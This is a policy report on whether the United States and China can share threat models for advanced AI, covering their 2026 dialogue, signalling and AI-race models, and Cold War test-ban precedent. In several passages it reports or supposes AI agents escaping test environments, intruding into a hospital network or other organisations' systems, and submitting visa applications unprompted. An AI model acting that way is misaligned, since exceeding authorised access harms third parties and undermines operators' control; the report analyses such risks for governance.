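# Shared threat models for advanced AI: can the United States and China agree on the risk?

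## What it means for two governments to share a threat model

On 25 September 2026, as Xi Jinping ended a state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026), while the White House called it the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

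Both governments described the purpose of the talks as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Officials can exchange views for years and still mean different things by "risk". To achieve more, the two governments would need to agree on what could go wrong and have some understanding of what each would do about it. The September agreement did not settle most of this. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what either side would have to tell the other.

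### The parts of a threat model

In computer security, a threat model is a structured account of how a system could come to harm. A usable threat model for AI has six parts. The first three are the hazard (the harmful event), the actor (whoever or whatever causes it), and the pathway (the steps that lead from ordinary operation to harm). The other three are the event's likelihood, its severity, and the warning signs that would precede it. Two governments share a threat model when both accept it and would act on it, whether or not they publish it jointly.

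Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. While working on network-security problems, the agent breaks into a hospital network in China without orders from anyone. The hazard is the intrusion and the resulting disruption of care. The actor is the agent, though the company could have stopped it. The pathway might run through a badly configured barrier between the test computers and the internet, then an unpatched login server at the hospital, then an administrator's reused password.

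Likelihood is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on how many agents are running, how well their operators isolate them and how many hospitals have weak servers. Agents under test do sometimes reach live systems. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. That incident was far less serious than a hospital break-in, and it is little help in estimating how often a break-in would occur. Severity could range from an afternoon of using paper charts to deaths in an emergency ward. As for warning signs, the company might notice the agent trying repeatedly to reach addresses outside the test, and the hospital might notice strange logins at night.

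The two governments would probably disagree about who was responsible. The company's engineers would see a test that went wrong. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American addresses, and at first they could not easily tell a stray agent from an operation by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. If they believed it was an accident, it would be sensible to ask for help in closing the hole, but if they believed it was an attack, asking for help would look naive and retaliation would look prudent. A shared threat model therefore also has to include some agreed way of working out who caused an event.

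### Common dangers, and the danger that divides

Most discussion of advanced AI deals with four classes of hazard. The first is misuse by third parties, such as a criminal group that uses a model to attack a power grid or a terrorist cell that uses one to design a pathogen. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it; the hospital case is a small example. The third is military accident or escalation, in which a faulty machine recommendation starts or widens a fight that neither side wanted. The fourth is deliberate use by the rival government, which might order espionage, sabotage, or an AI-assisted attack.

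Misuse by third parties, loss of control and military accident can be shared dangers because neither government wants them to happen. If China prevents a terrorist from extracting a pathogen design from a Chinese model, Americans are safer too, and China gives up little by explaining how it did so. Deliberate use by the rival is different because the attacker intends the harm, so any information that helps the defender puts the attacker at a disadvantage. The two governments may describe this danger in identical words and still have nothing to cooperate on, since each is the attacker in the other's threat model.

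Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised both kinds of hazard in a single television interview in November 2026, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that cyberattackers were using.

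The classes overlap at the edges, most of all for cyberattack. A model that helps a criminal find holes in hospital software will also help an intelligence service find them, so a government that explains in detail how it tests for this skill reveals something about its own cyber capabilities. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls cyber particularly sensitive to discuss because of Chinese cyber operations against American critical infrastructure, the distillation of American models (training another model on their outputs) and long-standing American concern about cyber theft of intellectual property. It suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest place to start, since neither side wants such capabilities to spread to third parties. Both sides fear military accidents involving AI, but each would also like the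 speed AI offers. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, said that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

Most of these hazards concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by running large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and correcting the numbers until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days. Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, because better methods get more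 capability out of each operation. It appeals to diplomats because outsiders can observe chips, buildings and electricity more easily than what a model can do.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone download, run and alter these open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, note that almost all Chinese models are open-weight (the paper uses the looser term "open-source") and that a developer has difficulty keeping safeguards in place once users can modify the model without the developer's knowledge. This changes the pathway for third-party misuse, because the developer can't cut off a suspicious user, as the owner of a closed model can, or recall copies that people have already downloaded.

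### Four levels of agreement

"The two sides agree on the risk" can mean several things, some much more significant than others. This report uses four tests to tell them apart in every case below, from Soviet and American measurements of nuclear explosions to the summits of 2026.

1. Both governments name the hazard. Nuclear, biological and chemical misuse of AI meets this test, since official documents in both countries mention it, as Asia Society points out.
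2. Both accept the same evidence. In the hospital case, American and Chinese investigators would read the same logs and conclude that the agent had acted without orders. For an event that has not yet happened, they would accept the result of the same test on the same model.
3. Both accept a threshold at which the hazard becomes serious. They might settle that any intrusion that interrupts patient care counts, and that a scan of the hospital's public website does not.
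4. Both commit to an action when the threshold is reached. The American government might promise to telephone within six hours and hand over the company's logs, and the Chinese government to hold off retaliation until its experts have read them.

One government can set a threshold without the other. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that provides for a benchmark of cyber capabilities. A model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The benchmark is classified because officials reasonably fear that publishing it would reveal too much about American cyber operations, but Chinese officials cannot accept a threshold they are not allowed to see. Governments may also take the levels out of order, for example by installing a hotline, which is a promise about action, before they agree on what it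 is for.

Analysts disagree about how far up this scale the new dialogue should aim. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly about a short list of hazards: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could wreck critical infrastructure. They reject bargaining in favor of what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" action, in which each side adopts whatever precautions it finds sensible for its own reasons. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities.

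The disagreement depends on what kind of action the hazard requires. Parallel action is enough when a precaution helps a country whatever the other side does. China, for example, benefits from patching its hospitals' software even if the United States patches none. Parallel action is much weaker when restraint requires a sacrifice that is worthwhile only if the rival shows restraint too, as with delaying a powerful model. Each government would then want a commitment from the other and a way to check it.

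### Agreement without trust, and agreement without publicity

Two governments can agree about the hazards posed by machines, criminals or accidents without trusting each other to tell the truth or keep their word. McGuire, for example, favours tighter controls on chip exports to China and argues that they would not rule out cooperation on AI safety.

Agreement on a hazard can increase distrust. Once both governments accept that agents sometimes escape, either can order a break-in and blame a runaway agent. The Chinese official who takes the call about the hospital may fully believe that such accidents happen and still doubt that this was one. Evidence that he could check himself would help. Verification, the procedures parties use to check claims and commitments, therefore matters more as the talks move from naming hazards to acting on them.

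Two governments may also agree privately while they disagree in public. Their leaders speak to voters, companies and allies as well as to each other, and admitting danger can look like weakness in a race or like an argument for regulation. Some of the evidence may come from intelligence services and cannot be made public. Before the September summit, Trump's public position was a poor guide to what his negotiators were doing. He wrote that SI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent, also before the summit, said that the two sides had discussed a formal mechanism for communicating about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, as reported in Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

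Unpublished agreements are hard to assess, though. According to VOA, the November understanding on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, so Bessent's account is the only evidence for its details. Xi may hold exactly the view Bessent described, or he may have agreed to something vaguer.

Governments can also agree on wording without agreeing on what it means. In May 2026 both governments endorsed "strategic stability", but Liu compared the two official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and concluded that they meant different things by it. The presence or absence of a joint text is therefore only weak evidence of whether two governments share a threat model. The risks a government tests for and the information it orders its companies to report are probably better evidence, especially as each side has reasons to exaggerate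 or conceal.

### Who handles AI risk in each government

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between unofficial experts Track 2; Track 1.5 meetings mix the two. The new dialogue is Track 1, and trade negotiators run it. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Ministry of Commerce placed it under the existing economic and trade consultations, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, and said the two had already held a first session. Neither man's staff evaluates AI models; others do that work and hold most of the power to act on the results.

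| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the dialogue | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng |
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department; the National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks | No central agency; institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Controlling release | No licensing body; the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access through export controls | Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers generative AI services and requires security assessments |
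| Cyber defence and intelligence | NSA; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; Office of the National Cyber Director | Ministry of State Security; Ministry of Public Security |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Asia Society calls the resulting problem an expertise-authority gap. CAISI has the largest pool of people in the American government who know how to test frontier models, and it has voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. But it can only make recommendations and cannot stop a release. In June 2026 administration officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. Its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of institutes and think tanks. The network does no testing itself, although several of its members do. Above them are ministries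 with overlapping mandates, and a foreign ministry that represents China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the others.

Each level of agreement requires different people. Diplomats can name a hazard by themselves. To accept the same evidence, each government needs testers whom the other side's testers can take seriously. To commit to an action, it needs officials who can give orders to companies and security services. Neither government has put those people in one institution. Asia Society still regards mistrust as fundamental, but it argues that even leaders who want cooperation may find that no office can carry it out.

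The American side has changed since that analysis appeared in July 2026. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with 120 days to report on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. Clayton has since taken temporary charge of the White House cyber office, according to Vedomosti's *В США назначили временного главу управления Белого дома по кибербезопасности* (2026). One official now holds more authority, though his task force so far only advises. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force would examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Without such a requirement, Washington could warn Beijing only about the runaway agents that American companies chose to disclose or that its own agencies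 found.

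## Why each side may exaggerate or conceal

Each government knows things about its own country's AI that the other cannot easily find out, and each has reasons to distort what it shares. It can overstate or understate what its AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. The same speaker often combines overstatement with understatement. For example, a company may tell investors that its new model beats every competitor, then tell legislators a week later that nobody need worry about it. Officials also misdescribe the other country's systems, mostly by exaggerating them, because a frightening rival helps to win budgets and votes.

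### Why states do not simply tell each other the truth

The standard account comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon wanted to know why states fight when war is costly and some settlement should leave both sides better off. In his example, two states bargain over 100 dollars. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays 20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, each expects 30 from war, so any split that gives both more than 30 is better than fighting. If each is certain of winning, each expects 80 and will not take less, so no split can satisfy both.

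The two sides could clear up such a disagreement by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that they often have reasons not to. Both want to avoid a war, but each also wants a good deal, so each has a motive to exaggerate its strength or resolve in the hope of winning concessions. Each also has a motive to hide its strength when revealing it would invite attack or spoil a plan. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and a better idea of how far its own army had improved. But it could not use this knowledge to persuade Russia to reach an agreement, because the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed explanation of how Japan meant to win would have helped them prevent it.

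An AI power faces the same problem with cyber capabilities, which can stop working once they are demonstrated. Suppose Washington wanted to convince Beijing that a new American model could break into the control systems of a Chinese power grid. Simply asserting it would sound like a bluff. Beijing would believe a demonstration, but Chinese engineers would then fix the vulnerability it used.

Fearon also allows for honest disagreement, since analysts with the same facts may interpret a complicated subject differently. AI leaves room for such disagreement. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way intelligence agencies count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Some of the difference between American and Chinese assessments is therefore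 probably honest. Outsiders have trouble telling how much, so a government that misstates its position can claim that it simply reads the evidence differently.

### Missiles and anthrax

In the missile gap of the late 1950s, exaggeration backfired. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, declared in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Soviet leaders hoped that the United States would think itself far behind, give up the competition and yield to their demands. The US Air Force did think the Soviet Union was far ahead, with hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the American response was to build faster. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years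 later the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the buildup might not have happened if Moscow had backed up its claims. That seems doubtful. Moscow did back up its claims about satellites by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the American government promptly gave its own delayed satellite project priority. (Their explanation is that the satellite race was close, so that proof of the rival's progress spurred the Americans on.)

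Soviet leaders hid their biological weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention, agreeing on paper that such weapons were a hazard and promising not to develop or stockpile them. The convention provides no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then expanded a secret programme, part of it in closed cities that most maps left out. Hiding the weapons also meant hiding the danger. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed scores of people, the authorities blamed tainted meat, and Russia's government did not admit the truth until 1992. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Soviet biologists said they had put performance ahead of safety partly because they feared the United States might catch up. President Nixon had renounced the American programme in 1969.

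### Who gains in Washington and Beijing

Governments and AI industries are made up of people with different interests. The table lists what each group could gain from exaggeration or concealment, but these motives do not prove that anyone has acted on them.

| Act | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating its own capability | Leaders bargain from strength; companies attract investors | Leaders can say that export controls have failed; companies win users abroad |
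| Understating its own capability | The military and intelligence services protect their tools; companies avoid regulation | The military keeps the advantage of surprise; companies avoid sanctions and tighter chip controls |
| Overstating risk | Regulators gain staff and powers; large developers gain rules that small competitors cannot afford | Regulators and security agencies gain control over companies; diplomats gain an argument for slowing American laboratories |
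| Understating risk | Companies release models sooner; leaders avoid blame for a slowdown | Developers keep publishing open-weight models; officials avoid admitting that they lack control |

In May 2026, while Trump was visiting Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). By September he was warning that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* interpreted these comments as aimed at Americans who object to large data centres near their homes. The two statements are consistent, since a country can lead a race and fear losing it, but he emphasised the US lead when discussing talks with China and the danger of losing when he wanted Americans to accept construction.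 A Chinese analyst would learn little from them about how large the Treasury thinks the gap is.

American companies have also found the Chinese threat useful. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI opposed some regulations, including limits on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The paper also quotes the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it was important to take actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in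 confrontation inflated a foreign threat. Armed services are another such group. The Air Force, whose estimates contributed to the belief in a missile gap, was also going to operate the new American missiles.

Bessent suspects the large AI laboratories of a different exaggeration. He told a congressional committee that they must not achieve "regulatory capture", in which companies steer the rules in their own favor, because it would stop innovation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. On that view, a laboratory talks up danger so that Congress will pass rules that only a rich company can follow. Some laboratories may well do this, but it doesn't explain well why more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support international efforts to slow the automation of AI development.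 A slowdown would hurt their own employers as well as smaller competitors.

Chinese speakers also have reasons to exaggerate or conceal. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would never allow any country to achieve AI dominance and was therefore pushing for AI leadership, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Gao does not speak for the government, and such a boast is natural before a foreign audience that might choose between American and Chinese technology. But success can also draw threats of sanctions. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recalls that Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier. The next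 Chinese developer with an impressive model may prefer to publicize it less.

When discussing AI risk, the Chinese leadership has said more about principles than about China's own models. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank close to the Democratic Party, guesses that the Communist Party worries mainly about an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model, because the Party believes it controls its own laboratories. If that is right, Chinese officials could understate the danger at home in good faith. Xiao adds that Beijing had not published a clear agenda for the talks by early September. An outsider could read that as concealment, or as a sign that Chinese officials had not yet agreed among themselves.

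### The claim that China will not pause

"We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If he is right, American restraint achieves nothing, and there is little point in agreeing on a level of danger at which both sides would stop. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump took a similar line that month, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

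Bessent's sentence combines a claim about what China is doing now with a claim about what it would do if the United States stopped. The evidence on the first is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who holds that nearly all the talk of such a race has come from people and organisations tied to the United States. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for instance by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that nothing else would matter if the United States lost.

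On the other hand, the heads of the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek and Z.ai have begun to discuss AGI in public, according to Xiao, and Xi has been open about wanting China to lead in AI. A country can decline to race for superintelligence and still intend to keep improving its models. So the evidence is against the strong claim that China is racing for world domination, but it gives some support to the weaker claim that Chinese companies will carry on as they are.

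Nobody has tested what China would do if the United States offered to stop. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue Bessent described in November contains no commitment to slow development. Without a test, much depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the ranking that advocates of racing seem to have in mind. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would race even if it were certain that China had stopped.

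Bessent's "because" implies a different ranking, in which a pause would be worth having if China paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) covers this case in an economic model of competing companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If they cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the other will stop first. Seeing the rival more clearly would help here, but it would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

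*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In its model, governments choose between a complete pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The model also varies how much the winner gains over the loser, from nothing to everything. A government that expects the loser to be subjugated will accept a great deal of risk. One that expects to come second and catch up later has more reason to prefer a moratorium, and can do so purely out of self-interest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. They find it implausible that China is certain to race, and add that American behaviour affects China's decision.

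The claim that the United States can't pause is also too strong, given recent events. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training on new models after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. These interruptions were short, so they don't show that the United States could sustain a long halt.

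### The suspicion that safety means containment

Many in Beijing suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way of holding China back. In late August 2026, China Central Television published a post that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's conditions for talks. The broadcaster called for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", in the translation used by the Center for American Progress. It also said Washington must show that the rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its models. China's Ministry of Commerce called the proposed sanctions double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

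American officials have given Chinese negotiators good reason to ask which risk the United States means when it proposes to "reduce AI risk." In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" that the United States faces on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He has told Congress that it is very important to keep advanced chips away from other countries and that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology. If China's success is itself the biggest risk, then anything that slows China reduces risk, and an American proposal to reduce risk could be a proposal to slow China.

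However, the American government has restricted its own companies, which it presumably would not do if safety were purely a pretext. The Center for American Progress describes the unpublished framework that followed Trump's June executive order as effectively a licensing system, and says it exempts Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI also agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. At least for a time, then, American models faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones did.

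A sceptic in Beijing could reply that the framework is secret, so Chinese officials can't confirm that it binds anybody. An export control on an American model also keeps it away from Chinese users. And the administration reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models but held off after American technology companies objected, so the exemption isn't evidence of goodwill. Even so, weeks of lost sales for Anthropic at home are hard to explain as a move against China. Washington probably both fears the technology and wants to keep China behind, so the sceptic is right about one motive but wrong to think it is the only one.

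### When a warning carries information

Each side therefore receives warnings from a rival that would benefit from being believed. Fearon showed formally that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side does best to ignore it, because a weak state and a strong one would say the same thing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The warning was sincere, but German leaders had already dismissed such talk as "blustering".

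In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such cheap talk can convey. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message, with no direct penalty for lying. The receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) describe the two as a biased expert and an uninformed decision maker, who interprets the expert's advice in light of the bias. Crawford and Sobel found that the sender divides the range of possible truths into blocks and reveals only which block the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer.

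In a simple example, danger lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants its precautions to match the danger exactly, while the sender wants them 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual precautions and its ideal. The sender can convey at most whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The receiver sets its precautions at the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the sender would like precautions of 0.4, halfway between those two responses, so it gains nothing by reporting the wrong range. If the sender wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the receiver's ideal, no message would carry any information.

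Two rival states may well be that far apart. In the following invented example, state A knows whether a new kind of AI is highly dangerous and state B does not. "Restraint" means B holds back its own AI development.

| | Danger is high | Danger is low |
|---|---|---|
| Value to B of its own restraint | +10 | −4 |
| Value to A of B's restraint | +6 | +5 |
| Cost to A of pausing first | 3 | 7 |

B initially puts the chance that the danger is high at 20%. Restraint is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2 to B, so B races. It would hold back if it put the chance above 4/14, or about 29%. A wants B to hold back whether the danger is high or low, so A issues a warning either way. B can work this out, so its estimate stays at 20%. Even if A's warning is true, B can't distinguish it from the one A would give if the danger were low.

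Now suppose that A can pause its own development where B can see it. When danger is high, the pause costs A 3 and brings it 6, so A gains. When danger is low, the pause costs 7 and brings 5, so A loses. A therefore pauses only if danger is high, and B can infer from the pause that danger is high and hold back. This costly signal depends on the costs in the table's last row. If a pause cost A only 3 when danger was low, A would pause just to fool B, and B would learn nothing. There is some reason to expect a pause to cost less when danger is high, since a company would hesitate to sell a model it could not control and so gives up less by shelving it. B also needs a rough idea of A's costs, which A has reasons to misstate.

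By this reasoning, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 were better evidence of danger than any speech. They were weaker evidence than the pause in the example, because both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. A skeptical Chinese observer could attribute the pauses to repairs and legal advice.

A test that A cannot rig would also give B credible evidence, without requiring A to pause. If the test raises an alarm in 80% of cases where danger is high and 10% of cases where it is low, B should expect a true alarm with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and a false one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After an alarm, the chance that danger is high is 0.16 out of 0.24, or 67%, and restraint is worth about 5.3 to B. Without an alarm, B's estimate of that chance falls to about 5%, and B keeps racing with more reason than before.

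The test does not have to be very accurate, since B would still act on an alarm if the false alarm rate were as high as 50%. It matters much more that A cannot rig the result, because if A could set off the alarm whenever it liked, B would be back at 20%. That is hard to ensure between two countries that already dispute evaluations of each other's models and fear what a visiting inspector might learn. Fearon mentions reputation as another solution, since states that deal with each other repeatedly over similar matters can build one that a false warning would damage. The AI talks are too new for either side to have much of a reputation.

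### Whether disclosure makes a race safer

States do not reveal enough, but some models of technology races suggest that revealing more can make matters worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone. The model also includes a level of enmity between teams, and at the maximum, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

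They then compared three situations that differ in what teams know about capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and capability ranging from 0 to 2, the model's formulas give a disaster risk of zero when neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and about 42% when both teams know both. A leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay in front when capabilities are public. When they are private, only teams that know they are weak take large risks, and they seldom win.

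The ranking depends on the inputs. With half the enmity and a capability range of 0 to 1, the same formulas give a risk of 56% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public, so openness is safer. The risk is still lowest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own.

The result also assumes that the higher score always wins, which a government planner would find odd. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed this assumption in a model with two states instead of several teams. Safety, enmity and disaster work in much the same way, but luck also affects who wins. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is half a point higher wins about 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and about 95% of the time at 6. Higher decisiveness mostly increases the danger, because dropping a precaution does more to improve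 a state's chance of winning.

States that know each other's capabilities take more care if they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they are level. When decisiveness is high, the second effect can outweigh the first, as Armstrong and colleagues found. Otherwise, public information is safer than private information. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example with high enmity in which public information becomes more dangerous once decisiveness passes about 6. They also find that the danger is greater if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This probably fits AI better than their basic model, in which only the winner can cause one, because an AI agent can escape from the second-best laboratory too.

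Whether openness about capabilities would help the United States and China depends partly on how much a small lead in AI is worth. Bessent talks as though it were worth everything. If both governments believe that, announcing that they are nearly level could be about the most dangerous disclosure either could make. Kimi K3 arrived close behind the American models, which suggests that leads do not last long, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would erode any advantage. Short-lived leads would favour disclosure. But governments act on what they believe, and exaggerated talk of a winner-takes-all race may push both towards a contest in which candour is risky.

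Overstatement can also be dangerous if the rival takes it seriously. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. It attributes this risk more to the difficulty of making binding promises than to private information. A leader who boasts of an approaching breakthrough gives the other side reason to worry about both.

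Ignorance of a rival's progress has also led to danger. The American government did not know how close Germany was to an atomic bomb, and Emery-Xu and colleagues give this as one reason the Manhattan Project put development ahead of safety. Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

All of these results concern who is ahead. In both models the competitors already know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety, so neither model supports hiding evidence of danger. A state that misjudged the danger would choose the wrong level of safety however much it knew about its rival. A laboratory can sometimes share evidence of danger without revealing how its next model compares with anyone else's, for example by explaining how an agent got out of a test environment. Separating the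 two kinds of information is much harder in cyber security.

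## How Washington and Moscow came to agree on measuring nuclear tests

For three decades the United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether either could test a nuclear weapon in secret and how large the tests they detected had been. By 1990 they had agreed on how to measure an underground explosion, and each had let the other's scientists take those measurements on its territory. This agreement is the fullest precedent for rival governments settling on a common way to measure a threat they had assessed differently.

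### The Conference of Experts

Disarmament talks had stalled by 1957 because Washington wanted a working system of control before any political agreement and Moscow wanted a ban first. A halt to nuclear testing looked like a manageable first step. President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out how to detect violations, and Khrushchev, who had earlier called such talks a delaying tactic, accepted in May 1958.

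The experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania each sent a delegation. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), Washington balanced its group politically. Ernest Lawrence opposed a test ban, Robert Bacher moderately favoured one, and the chairman, James Fisk, counted as neutral. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told reporters that he expected the scientists to need no political guidance. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a diplomat, S. K. Tsarapkin, who appears beside Fedorov in a photograph from the opening, *Technical Conference on Nuclear Test Detection Meets in Geneva* (1958).

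Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), describes how politics influenced the conference anyway. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days trying to get a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. After that, they generally made detection sound easy, while the Western delegates stressed the difficulties. But evidence could still change the delegates' minds. The Soviets had used theory to estimate how far away a listening post could pick up the sound of an explosion in the air. Three Western scientists worked overnight through more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter. The Soviets then accepted the Western text with small changes.

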